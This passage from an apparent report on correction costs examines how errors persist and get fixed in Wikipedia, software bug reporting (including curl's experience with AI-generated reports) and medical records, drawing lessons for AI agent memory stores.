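Even blatant damage can last on such a page. In January 2006 someone deleted the entire text of the article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. People edited it only about once every 19 days, and Priedhorsky and colleagues suggest that its tens of thousands of readers may not have included a single Wikipedia editor. Across the site, they found essentially no correlation between how often people read an article and how often they edited it.

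Part of the watching is automatic. ClueBot NG, a program that finds and reverts vandalism on the English Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as natural experiments. The overall time to revert an edit almost doubled while the bot was down, though other editors and tools did eventually remove the bad edits. Human editors had the same page histories and could revert as easily as before, so the delay came from losing a fast way to find the damage and act on it. The outages weren't random, but a coincidence is less likely with four of them.

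### False claims that look true

Priedhorsky and colleagues could count damage only if somebody later reverted it, so their data treated a false sentence that nobody challenged as sound text. These survival figures therefore measure the speed of repair only for errors that people noticed.

They also had three judges sort 308 incidents by type, and some incidents fit more than one. Nonsense appeared in 53%, offensive material in 28% and misinformation in 20%. When at least two judges identified a mass deletion, all three agreed 82% of the time. For misinformation, the figure was only 45%, even though the judges knew that a later editor had reverted each edit, and they could spend a minute or two on research.

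Ordinary readers are in a worse position, since they usually open an article to learn about a subject they don't know well. In the article "Uchi-soto", on a Japanese social custom, an editor changed the translation of *uchi* from "inside" to "house". Both are correct translations, but only "inside" fits the article, and a reader would need to know Japanese well to see the problem. The QTM project at the University of Pennsylvania notes that automated tools also leave large amounts of vandalism undiscovered, because they have to be cautious about subtle cases to avoid flagging good edits.

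One way around the blind spot is to plant errors and see whether editors fix them. The philosopher P.D. Magnus did this in late 2007 and published the results as *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). He inserted small false claims into articles about philosophers, including one that Bertrand Russell had published a volume of poems under a pseudonym. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 of the 36 claims in his raw data, *Fibs in Wikipedia*, and marked three more as needing a citation. They had not touched the other 18, including the one about Russell.

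Every removal came within about 21 hours, and the only further response on the second day was one more request for a citation. One would expect this pattern if editors check changes while they are new and then move on to newer ones.

The removals also came in clusters. An editor who finds one false claim can look up everything else the same user has changed, and Magnus tried to leave little trail when he planted his claims. Even so, Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, reports that editors on vandal patrol fixed 20–25% of them. In the raw data, three people made at least nine of the 15 removals. If all the removals by each of these three count as one discovery, editors independently found and removed nine of the 30 claims.

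An unrelated act of vandalism drew attention to one claim. Magnus had written that David Hume wrestled with local sportsmen until he injured his shoulder, and nobody objected for almost 52 hours. Then a vandal turned a few sentences of the article into sexual nonsense. An editor undid the vandalism immediately and, two minutes later, marked the wrestling claim as needing a citation.

Other tests of this kind have given very different results. Jerz, who teaches writing for the internet, quotes a press account of an academic, Halavais, who planted false facts and saw editors delete all of them in under three hours. Durusau (2015) relays an experiment in which Gregory Kohs put misinformation into 30 articles and 63% of it lasted for weeks or months. Each experimenter chose his own falsehoods, and silly or badly hidden ones are easier to catch, so none of these percentages is a general survival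 rate. Magnus repeated his study in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and found "surprisingly similar results".

### The Seigenthaler biography

The best-known case of a plausible falsehood on Wikipedia is a short biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor who had once worked for Robert Kennedy. An anonymous user posted it as a joke on 26 May 2005. It claimed that people had for a time suspected Seigenthaler of a part in the murders of John and Robert Kennedy, and added, "Nothing was ever proven." According to The Signpost's *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005), an editor corrected a spelling mistake three days later but left the rest alone. Nobody changed the article again until 23 September, 120 days after it appeared.

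The text looked like an ordinary short biography, down to its cautious last sentence, and few other articles linked to it. The editor who fixed the spelling on the same page either didn't read the false claim or didn't doubt it.

Once somebody objected, reverting couldn't fix the article because it had never had a true version. The first person to correct it pasted in a biography from another website, which created a copyright problem, and a second editor had to rewrite the text the next day. The false version stayed in the page history until an administrator deleted it in early October. Seigenthaler (2005) recounts in *A false Wikipedia 'biography' sparks reflection* that Answers.com and Reference.com had copied the text automatically and kept it for three more weeks.

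Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder, had told an interviewer that volunteers corrected mistakes within minutes, and Seigenthaler wrote that his experience refuted this. Wales's description fits blanked pages and obscenities well, but it was badly wrong about an error that only a knowledgeable reader would recognise, on a page that almost nobody was watching. After the scandal, Wikipedia stopped unregistered users from creating new articles and tightened its sourcing rules for biographies of living people, so it no longer relied only on errors being easy to undo.

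Copies can also make a false claim harder to challenge. According to Wikipedia's article on its reliability, an invented nickname for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, lasted six years and spread to newspapers and books. By then, an editor looking for a source could have found several that repeated the nickname.

### Facts that go out of date

Watchlists and the recent changes page alert editors to edits. When an article stays the same and the facts change, neither gives any signal.

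Citations to retracted research show that errors on Wikipedia can last for years even though anyone can fix them. Retracting a paper doesn't change the Wikipedia articles that cite it, so the retraction doesn't appear on editors' watchlists. Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn research, reports on a study, first posted in September 2025, of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers. Just over half were in Wikipedia before the retraction. Editors corrected some of these quickly, but the median time to correction was 3.68 years. Another fifth of the citations were added after the retraction, with no warning to readers. Adding a retraction notice takes little work, and rewriting a passage that relied on the paper takes more, but neither takes years, so most of the delay probably came before anyone noticed the problem.

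Wikipedia depends on volunteers to work through problems like this, and making edits easier to reverse may have reduced their number. *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013) quotes the researcher Aaron Halfaker on tools built so that rejecting unwanted contributions would "waste as little effort as possible". *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) names these tools, along with stricter quality control, as one cause of a fall in the share of newcomers who stayed. An editor who can reject a clumsy first contribution with one click has less reason to improve it or explain what was wrong. If that drives people away, the site still removes obvious damage quickly but has fewer people with the specialist knowledge to catch a mistranslated Japanese word.

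### A memory store with one reader

Nobody patrols a personal agent's memory the way editors patrol Wikipedia. Usually only one person can see it, nobody gets an alert when the agent writes an entry, and often there is no visible history of changes. A memory store shared by an office is more like a wiki, if colleagues can read and edit it.

Most memory errors also look plausible. A vandalised article often looks damaged, but "User is vegetarian" looks the same whether it is true or false. When the user's life changes, an outdated entry stays in the store unchanged, like a citation to a paper that has since been retracted.

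The Wikipedia figures allow a rough estimate of how often an error survives when an entry has only one reader. Between the first view of an error and the hundredth, Wikipedia's readers fixed it about one time in 60. If a user notices and fixes a wrong entry at the same rate, an entry that the agent uses 18 times has a 74% chance of outlasting all 18 uses. She might do better, since she knows her own diet, or worse, since she sees the agent's answers and not the entry behind them. And if she has overlooked an error once, she may well overlook it again, whereas the next reader of a Wikipedia article is often someone else.

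A user correcting an AI agent's memory of her has two advantages over Wikipedia's editors. The memory store may be small enough to read in a few minutes, as it was for the ChatGPT users who donated their data, who had about 32 entries each. She also knows the facts about herself better than anyone else does. Seigenthaler would have seen immediately that his Wikipedia biography was false, but it lasted four months, partly because he had no reason to look at it.

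Wikipedia's volunteers don't fit the rule that people fix an error when their own expected gain exceeds the correction cost. Someone who restores a page she will never read again saves herself no time. She may care about other readers or simply enjoy the work, and a weak motive is enough because a revert takes seconds. One such person can protect an article for thousands of readers. Strangers don't help correct private memory, so a rule based only on personal gain probably fits agents better than it fits Wikipedia.

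One-click reversal also would not fix most of the errors that agents store. It would help when a rewrite makes a correct entry wrong, as when Mem0 changed the date of a user's artwork from August to October. But when an agent records an ignored proposal as a confirmed preference, there is no correct earlier version to restore, as was the case with Seigenthaler's biography.

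## Bug reports: when the finder cannot make the fix

Someone who finds a mistake in a program usually can't correct it herself, as a Wikipedia reader can, because she can't program, doesn't have the source code, or has no right to change the version everyone else uses. She can only describe the problem to the developers in a bug report and hope they act on it. Several people then share the correction cost, and the error stays if any of them finds their part too much work.

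### Who pays at each step

| Step | What it involves | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Noticing that the program did something wrong | User |
| Report | Describing the fault and how to trigger it | User |
| Triage | Deciding whether the fault is real, new and serious | Developers |
| Reproduction | Making the fault happen again on another machine | Developers, often with the user's help |
| Repair | Finding the cause, changing the code, testing the change | Developers |
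| Release | Publishing a new version and getting people to install it | Developers, then every user |

Daniel Stenberg has described these steps in detail for curl, a free program he founded that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, follows reports of vulnerabilities, bugs that an attacker could exploit. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) Someone on curl's seven-person security team usually replied to a report within an hour. Checking whether the claim was true then took hours to several days and usually involved more than one person. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem. The fix often takes less time than the assessment. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg puts the assessment at "hours to days per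 issue" and says that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

A worthwhile fix is less likely to happen when one person has to report the fault and another has to fix it. Suppose a fault will waste ten minutes for each of 1,000 users, or about 167 hours in all. Reporting it takes half an hour and fixing it takes the developers three hours. The fix is worth making, but a user who spends 30 minutes on a report saves at most ten, so each user does better to put up with the fault and hope that somebody else reports it.

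### What reporters know but leave out

Many people do file bug reports, but the reports often lack what developers need. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008), Bettenburg, Just and colleagues surveyed developers and reporters from three large open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. They asked developers which three items in a report had helped most, and reporters which three were hardest to provide. After discarding inconsistent answers, they had responses from 130 developers and 215 reporters. Each percentage below counts only people who had used or provided that item.

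| Item | Developers who put it in their top three for usefulness | Reporters who put it in their top three for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace (the functions that were running when the program failed) | 57% | 24% |
| Test case (a small example that triggers the fault) | 51% | 75% |
| Description of what happened | 33% | 2% |

The reporters knew what the developers wanted. Their ranking of what developers need had a correlation of 0.84 with the developers' own ranking. But the correlation between what developers found important and what reporters supplied was −0.04, which is essentially zero. Teaching people to write better reports would therefore achieve little unless the useful items also became easier to collect. These reporters were experienced, with at least 25 reports each, and a first-time reporter would probably do worse.

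Developers likewise weigh how much effort a report will take. One told Bettenburg and colleagues that a bug needing more than about an hour of setup to reproduce would have to be quite serious to get attention. Another said that well-known reporters get more attention, even when their reports are vague.

The second comment fits the findings of a Microsoft study. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (2010), Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues found that bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7 were more likely to be fixed if the person reporting them had a better reputation. Bugs were also more likely to be fixed if the people handling them were on the same team and worked near each other. The finding about reputation doesn't prove favouritism, because people with good reputations may simply report clearer or more important bugs. But a developer who can't tell from a report whether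 it is worth investigating has good reason to consider who sent it, and a newcomer who reports a real fault will sometimes be passed over.

### A fault that nobody reported

Some faults never reach the developers. Kruse, Smith and Clarke (2024), in *Hybrid electronic record*, compared prescriptions for patients going home after cataract surgery at four South African state hospitals, each with a different way of writing them. The hospital with electronic prescriptions had the highest error rate, with 494 errors in 487 prescriptions. In 248 cases the prescription left out which eye to treat, and in another 86 the medicine's strength was missing or wrong.

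Most of these errors came from the software, which had no way to record which eye to treat or the dose of an ointment. Adding both would have cut the error rate from 101% to 33%. Departments could ask the hospital's own IT centre for changes, and this one was simple to make. Kruse and colleagues looked into why nobody had made it and found that users had given the IT department no feedback about the problem since the system began 20 years earlier.

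That explanation shields the IT department from blame, and somebody may have complained without result. The errors are also breaches of prescribing rules, and the study doesn't say how many patients were harmed. But the 1,000-user example would lead one to expect silence. A doctor who doesn't specify which eye to treat loses little if a pharmacist or the patient works it out. A missing box is also easy to overlook, and doctors in the department rotated between hospitals, so any one of them could expect to use the software for only part of its life.

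Another of the hospitals used ink stamps that also left out the eye. It relied on doctors to add the eye by hand, but they rarely did. Even a workaround that takes only seconds can fail when busy people have to remember it every time.

### Collecting reports automatically

*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes Windows Error Reporting, a Microsoft system that collects data when a program fails, so the user has to do little more than agree to send it. Over ten years it gathered billions of reports from about a billion machines. For most failures it collects only a little information, and developers can ask for more when they need it.

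Nobody could have read billions of reports, so Microsoft also had to automate sorting them. The software groups reports into "buckets" of failures that seem to have the same cause. A bucket with a million reports shows developers that a fault is common, which no single user could have told them. Microsoft could also use the buckets to tell users about a fix.

Reports of the same fault have to be sorted into the same bucket, because only a large enough bucket triggers a bug report. Microsoft (2020) describes "bucket spray", in which the sorting rules rely on something that changes each time, such as a timestamp. A fault that occurs tens of thousands of times a day then produces tens of thousands of buckets with one report each. It looks like many rare faults, and no bug report is triggered.

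Automatic reporting also needs a failure that a machine can recognise. The South African prescribing software didn't crash when a doctor left out which eye to treat. An assistant also keeps running when its memory wrongly lists its user as vegetarian. It gives her a fluent answer that leaves out meat, and the only sign of the error may be that she asks again.

### Whether late fixes cost more

Unreported faults can stay in place for years, so it matters whether waiting makes them harder to fix. Barry Boehm, a pioneer of software economics, popularized the belief that it does, with estimates that the cost of a fix rises steeply the later in a project it comes. A good argument for this is that a design is easy to change on paper, but once programmers have built on it, they may have to change everything they built.

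*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, and its authors believed it was the largest study of the question. Issues resolved in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than issues resolved soon after they arose. Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effect varies across projects, so nobody should assume it without checking. Boehm's estimates could still be right for the projects they were based on.

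The age of an error in an agent's memory probably matters less than what the agent has built on it. A wrong entry about a user's diet that the agent has never used takes as long to delete after a year as it would on the first day. If the agent has used the entry to write 40 meal plans, someone may have to check all 40.

### When reports cost almost nothing

Curl's recent history shows what happens when bug reports become much easier to produce but not to triage. In April 2019 the project began paying for vulnerability reports, which gave finders a larger share of the gain from a fix. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg credits the scheme with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for a little over $100,000 in rewards.

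Language models then made it possible to write a convincing report without finding a bug. Stenberg's slides analyze one in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up. Sending such a report took almost no effort and might earn a reward, while the security team could need hours to show that it was false. The team confirmed more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities before 2025, but fewer than 5% in 2025.

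According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

Reports soon returned in larger numbers than before, but they were now good, Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). According to daily.dev's summary of the post, about 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI in some way.

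| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reports per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1–2 a week | over 15% | under 7 |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week | under 5% | over 20 |
| Spring 2026 | over 7 a week | 15–16% | 6–7 |

The 2024 volume is calculated from Stenberg's remark that reports in May 2026 were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. His 15% figure describes the years before 2025 in general.

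In 2025 the team wasted time because it had to read about three times as many reports as before for each real vulnerability. By spring 2026 that ratio had recovered, but real vulnerabilities were arriving about once a week instead of once a month. The new reports also included what developers had told Bettenburg and colleagues they wanted. Reporters in that survey found test cases the hardest item to provide, but Stenberg says that a working demonstration of a fault now takes "a prompt or two". The maintainers' workload grew even as the reports improved, partly because the team can't quickly dismiss a report that may well be right.

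Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October 2026 that about ten new reports a day had been arriving for several days. If each took half a day to assess, each day's reports added five days of work for a small team that also had a program to maintain.

Refusing reports is hard because if curl doesn't give a real vulnerability a catalogue number, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will assign one (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). The project did refuse all vulnerability reports for July 2026, and in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg calls this possibly its best decision in a long while. No emergency arose, existing customers weren't affected, and no worried company bought a support contract. But one quiet month is weak evidence about rare and serious attacks, and Stenberg says he doesn't yet know whether the pause gave attackers an advantage.

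From 26 October, the project asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone could help to assess and fix them. Stenberg didn't expect this to reduce the work per report, only to spread it over more people, which it seems to have done. In his email of 21 November 2026, he describes volunteers, many using AI, who pick up reported bugs and propose fixes. But someone has to check the fixes, so Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing other people's code. The project had already limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

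A batch of reports from Anthropic shows how much judgement remains. In November, the company's automatic scanner, which curl had signed up for, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner correctly identified a problem in 41 of the 45 cases, a very good rate for finding bugs, but it was much worse at rating their severity. One finding was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and the proposed change would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. Some of the other suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Nearly two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the bugs had still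 not been dealt with.

Stenberg also points out that AI tends to find faults that no user has run into. A person usually reports a fault because it got in her way, which shows that it matters to at least one user. A scanner's report provides no such evidence, so developers have to work out whether the fault is worth their time.

Another 25 findings from the scanner arrived in early December. In his email of 5 December 2026, Stenberg says that the team put them all off until after the next release, which already had 19 vulnerabilities to document and 43 patches to carry back to older versions. Curl's disclosure policy now asks reporters to "invest a few extra minutes" in explaining the problem briefly in their own words. This moves a little of the work back to the reporter, who can often shorten a report more easily than the team can read the long version.

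AI made it easier to find faults, then to demonstrate them, and then to propose repairs. Each time, more work reached the people who decide what is true, what matters and what is safe to change. Windows Error Reporting avoided much of this extra work because Microsoft automated both the reporting and the sorting.

### When an agent's user is a reporter and when she is a repairer

If an agent keeps its memory in files that the user can open, as Hermes does, the user is a repairer. She can change an entry without persuading anyone, but she has to do all the work herself. If the vendor controls the store and she can't edit the entry, she is a reporter, somewhat like a patient who asks a hospital to amend her record. Telling an assistant "I'm not vegetarian" is also a kind of report, but it goes to software instead of developers. She may get a polite acknowledgement without learning whether the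 software changed anything.

Her report should be much easier to assess than one about curl. A vendor can't check whether she eats meat but has little reason to doubt her, unless someone else might be using her account. Finding the cause is harder. The wrong answer depended on which entries the software retrieved that day, and she usually can't see them. The vendor's software has access to them, so it could attach them to her complaint automatically, as Windows Error Reporting does with crash data. She then wouldn't have to supply the part of a report that even Bettenburg's experienced reporters struggled to provide.

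Even a user who can edit everything in the memory store often can't fix the cause of a bad entry and can only report it. She can delete a preference that LangMem stored from a suggestion she ignored, but the step that writes memories would treat the next ignored suggestion the same way. Only someone who can change the software can stop that, and a single change would help every user. But each user sees only a few bad entries of her own, and she can delete them faster than she can write a report. The vendor may therefore hear as little about the fault as the South African IT department did about the missing eye.

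Agents could also check their own memories and send users the equivalent of bug reports, such as "Are you still vegetarian?" These questions take an agent very little effort, so it can easily ask too many. Among the ChatGPT users who donated their data, roughly three entries in 32 were doubtful. At that rate, an assistant that asked about every entry would ask about 11 questions for each doubtful one, a worse ratio than curl's in spring 2026. Each question might take the user only a few seconds, but unlike a maintainer, she doesn't feel responsible for the memory store and may soon start pressing "yes" without reading.

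## Medical records: when a correction needs permission

A patient who reads her medical record can often point to the exact sentence that is wrong, but she can't change it unless someone at the hospital, usually the doctor who wrote the note, agrees. Her correction cost therefore includes persuading a busy person who may not remember her visit.

### The steps of an amendment request

Patients in the United States have a legal right to ask for corrections under the privacy rule of HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. The rule binds healthcare providers and insurers, among others, and applies to the records they use to make decisions about patients. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), sets out the procedure. At a hospital it works like this:

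1. The patient asks for a change. The hospital may insist on a written request with a reason, if it has told patients so in advance.
2. The hospital has 60 days to act. It can extend this once, by up to 30 days, if it explains the delay in writing and gives a date.
3. The hospital can refuse on four grounds: the record is accurate and complete, someone else created it, it isn't among the records the rule covers, or the patient has no right to inspect it. The second ground lapses if the patient can show that the original author is probably no longer available.
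4. If the hospital agrees, it identifies the affected records and attaches the amendment or a link to it. It must also make reasonable efforts to tell anyone the patient names, and anyone it knows to hold the information who might rely on it to her detriment. Other providers that receive the notice have to amend their own records.
5. If the hospital refuses, it explains why in plain language. The patient can file a statement of disagreement, and the hospital can write a rebuttal. The hospital must then include the dispute, or an accurate summary of it, whenever it discloses the contested information.

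A patient who doesn't write a statement can ask the hospital to send out her request and its refusal instead. She can also complain to the hospital or to the federal health department.

The hospital only has to attach the amendment and can leave the original text in place. This preserves what earlier doctors read when they made their decisions, but a doctor in a hurry may read the wrong sentence without following the link to the amendment.

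*Patient-initiated electronic health record amendment requests* (Hanauer, Preib and colleagues, 2014) describes how patients requested corrections at the University of Michigan Health System. A patient who wanted her full notes had to submit a written request form and pay for copies, at $1.16 a page for the first 20 pages and 58 cents a page for the next 30, so 50 pages cost $40.60. If she found an error, she had to phone, write to or visit the records department for a second form, which the first form didn't mention. The department worked out which document she meant and asked the clinician responsible, who could write a reply or tick one of four standard reasons for refusal.

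*A Nordic Perspective on Patient Online Record Access* (Hägglund, Kharko and colleagues, 2024) notes that US law now requires providers to give patients free access to their electronic records, with few exceptions. Patients can therefore read their records and find errors more easily than before, but they still need somebody's approval to correct them.

### How few errors lead to a request

The evidence on how errors in medical records become corrections comes from four studies of different groups of patients. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey of 22,889 patients at three US health systems who had read their visit notes. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* (Fagerlund, Bärkås and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey of 6,157 people in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden. *Prevalence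 and Factors Associated with Patient-Requested Corrections to the Medical Record* uses a national survey of US adults from 2017 and 2019. Hanauer and colleagues reviewed the amendment requests kept by Michigan's records department from March 2006 to December 2012.

| Stage | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a mistake | US patients who had read their notes | 21% |
| Found a mistake | Users of mental healthcare in four countries | 48% |
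| Took any action | Those in the four countries who had found a mistake or an omission | 54% |
| Asked for a correction online in the past year | US users of patient portals | 6.5% |
| Filed a formal amendment request | Michigan, as a share of requests to see a chart | 0.2% |
| Got the change approved | Individual changes requested at Michigan | 50% |

These figures can't be multiplied together because the groups differ too much. Some of the drop also reflects corrections that patients and doctors settled in conversation, which Michigan's files don't record. Still, the share of US note readers who found a mistake is about a hundred times the share of Michigan chart requests that led to a formal amendment request.

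In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 42% of patients who had found a mistake called it serious, and 10% called it very serious. The very serious mistakes most often concerned a diagnosis or the patient's medical history, and 6.5% of them were notes about somebody else. One patient's doctor had read only the summary of a pathology report, which listed two positive lymph nodes. The patient noticed that the full report listed three, which changed her treatment options.

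Only 22% of the invited patients replied, and nobody checked their reports against the facts, so 21% isn't a measured error rate. It could be too low, since patients who read more or know more find more errors. Among those who had read at least four notes, 27% had found a mistake, compared with 10% of those who had read one. Among those who worked in healthcare, 31% had found a mistake, compared with 19% of those who didn't.

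The higher figure from the four countries is partly due to the kind of care patients received. In the Norwegian answers to the same survey, 49% of mental healthcare patients reported errors, compared with 27% of patients who had received other care (Wang, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023, *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*). How much of the record patients can see also matters. In Estonia, where the portal showed mental healthcare patients only a summary of each case, 21% reported errors, compared with 51% in Sweden.

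### Why patients leave errors alone

When Fagerlund and colleagues asked people what they had done about a mistake or omission, 46% said they had done nothing, 26% had mentioned it at their next visit, and 16% had phoned. Raising an error during a visit takes a minute or two of an appointment the patient was already going to attend, which may be why more people waited than called.

Of the 1,696 people who took no action, roughly 800 or more left alone a mistake or omission that they considered at least somewhat important. In about 900 answers, people called the worst mistake or omission unimportant or said they weren't sure. Even if each of those answers came from a different person who did nothing, about 800 people would remain. A lack of complaints is poor evidence that a record is right, as with the South African prescribing software that no doctor complained about.

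Hanauer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only half of the patients who found errors tried to have them corrected. The main reason the others gave was that the error seemed minor, followed by not knowing whom to contact. *Prevalence and Factors Associated with Patient-Requested Corrections to the Medical Record* suggests that patients may also worry about upsetting their clinician. This worry is part of the correction cost, although it can't be measured in minutes, and it has no obvious counterpart in correcting software.

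People say they are more willing to respond to errors than this. Lear, Freise and colleagues (2022), in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, asked 445 users of a British patient portal what they would like to be able to do about an error. Most (61%) wanted to flag it to a professional, and 20% wanted to correct it themselves. The question was hypothetical, and people often overestimate what they will get round to doing, as participants in Sunstein's payment-form experiment did.

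The preference for a professional makes sense, since only 41% of these users said they definitely understood the information on the portal. That figure also suggests that patients would rarely use a power to edit. *Patients Managing Their Medical Data in Personal Electronic Health Records*, a review of earlier research, found that in studies where making changes was optional, between 0.2% and 22% of registered users changed their core medical data. The lowest figure came from Michigan.

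Patients may correct more errors if they are asked at the right moment. For The Record, a trade magazine, reports on a pilot at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, that invited patients to comment on their medication lists before an appointment. Of the patients who completed the form, 89% asked for changes, and pharmacists accepted 67% of the updates after phoning patients. People with an error to report were probably more likely to fill in the form. But the pilot also spared patients much of the work of requesting a correction, because they knew where to look, what to do and that someone would read their answers before the appointment.

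### What happens after a patient asks

Hanauer and colleagues mention cases at Michigan in which requests failed because nobody could find the document that the patient wanted changed. A request can also go unanswered. For *Provider and information technology operations staff perspectives*, Saiju, Umakanth and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine doctors and IT staff at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. One doctor said a patient's request "sort of sits there perpetually" if nobody deals with it.

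Another doctor explained how this happens. A clinician can easily change the record during a visit, but afterwards the system closes that part of it, and reopening it is hard. The patient has to go to the records department, whose staff don't want to change clinical information because they aren't clinicians, so they send the question back to the doctor. A correction that would have taken one sentence during the visit may now take a form, two departments and two months. Menzies and colleagues found no consistent rise in the effort needed to fix software faults late, but here the procedure itself makes late corrections harder.

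At Michigan, 181 patients submitted 205 forms over nearly seven years, during which the hospital treated about 1.1 million people. The forms contained 818 requests, about four per form.

| What the patient wanted | Requests | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| To correct wrong information | 636 | 49.7% |
| To add missing information | 128 | 58.6% |
| To remove information that was correct | 54 | 27.8% |

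Clinicians approved requests much more often when the patient had seen the information on the hospital's new portal or on a summary received after a visit. They approved 35 of these 36 requests. The portal and summaries showed medication lists, allergies and test results but not doctors' narrative notes, and clinicians and patients can probably agree more easily on whether someone takes a drug than on whether she was argumentative.

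For everyone else, the chance of refusal is another reason not to ask. For the former vegetarian in the earlier example, the fix was worth 25.2 minutes and took 20. If she also needed an approval that was granted only half the time, trying to fix the entry would be worth 12.6 minutes on average, so she would leave it alone.

A patient's persistence can also decide whether a record is changed. One Michigan clinician refused a change, then later agreed to it to stop the patient's emails about it. The patient may have been right, but that was not why the clinician agreed.

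### Copies and returning errors

Doctors often build a new note by copying parts of an old one, which Bell and colleagues list among the ways errors spread. In one respondent's account, the patient had been sober for six years, but the record listed the patient as a social drinker, and each new doctor who read it believed it.

A copied sentence is harder to correct than an original one because the person who pasted it can't vouch for it. Hanauer and colleagues read 51 refusals that clinicians had explained in their own words. In seven, the clinician said the disputed text came from earlier records. One wrote, "The sentence is copied in its entirety from the admission MD note." Under the HIPAA rule, a hospital can also refuse to amend a record that another organisation created. A patient may therefore have to trace the sentence to the hospital where it was first written, persuade that hospital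 to correct it, and rely on it to notify the others. It has to notify only those the patient names and those it knows might rely on the error.

Penicillin-allergy labels are an example of recurrence, the return of an error after someone has apparently corrected it. Many people carry the label because of a childhood rash, and a test later shows that they can take the drug safely. A doctor removes the label, but it may remain in a pharmacy's system, another hospital's records or an old discharge letter. The patient may also keep telling nurses that she is allergic. Anyone who fills in an allergy list from these sources puts the label back, and it then looks like a new finding.

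Deleting the label makes this more likely, since an empty field gives the next nurse no reason to doubt what she is copying. An entry such as "tested, not allergic" would give her a reason, so the HIPAA approach of attaching a correction has an advantage over deletion here.

The same approach could fail in an agent's memory. If the software stores a correction as a separate entry, a search may retrieve only the wrong belief, with no link to the correction. A correction has to appear wherever the old belief would, including in derived memories that repeat the belief in other words.

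### Why refusal is sometimes right

Patients can misread a record or misremember a visit. One Michigan doctor had written that a blood culture result was pending, and was baffled by a patient who thought the note said it was positive. Other patients understand the record but want accurate information removed. *Prevalence and Factors Associated with Patient-Requested Corrections to the Medical Record* mentions a man who asked his doctor to remove correctly recorded concerns about his eyesight because he feared for his job. At Michigan, clinicians refused 13 of 14 requests to remove valid information about drug-seeking behaviour.

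A medical record also documents what clinicians thought at the time. Staff at Michigan had sent one man to the psychiatric emergency department because he seemed delusional. He later asked for a change to his record, saying he had been pretending. His doctor replied that the note accurately reported the staff's assessment, even if he had been faking. The man and his doctor could both be right, because "he was delusional" and "we judged him to be delusional" are different claims. Anyone reviewing his treatment would need to know what the staff had concluded, even if they were wrong.

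Hospitals are also responsible for how they use the information. An IT worker told Saiju and colleagues that if a hospital copied a patient-altered biopsy result into its records and a doctor relied on it, the hospital could be sued for the missed treatment. The interviewees objected to letting patients overwrite entries directly. They wanted patients' edits to appear in the record the way documents from another hospital do, so that a clinician could review them before anything changed. All nine interviewees worked at one institution, on the side that grants permission.

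This doesn't show that most refusals are justified, because no one has checked which of the Michigan requests were true, and the clinicians were judging complaints about their own notes. In 22 of the 51 refusals they wrote themselves, clinicians said little more than that the record was correct. One clinician refused because of having "no recollection of this case from 5 years ago", which is as much a reason to doubt the clinician's memory as the patient's.

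Requiring permission for corrections is harder to justify for most of what a personal agent stores than for medical records, because the user knows the facts best and no doctor has to defend a past decision based on the entry. It is easier to justify when an entry concerns someone else. If an office agent has recorded that the finance director rejected a budget, the employee whose budget it was shouldn't be able to change that record alone. Keeping old versions of entries would meet much of the need to know what the agent's memory contained when it acted, without making the user ask permission to correct the current version.

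### The right to rectification in Europe

In European law, the right to correct personal data extends well beyond medical records. Under Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data "without undue delay" and to fill in incomplete data. The organisation normally has a month to respond and can take two more for difficult requests. It must also pass the correction on to anyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

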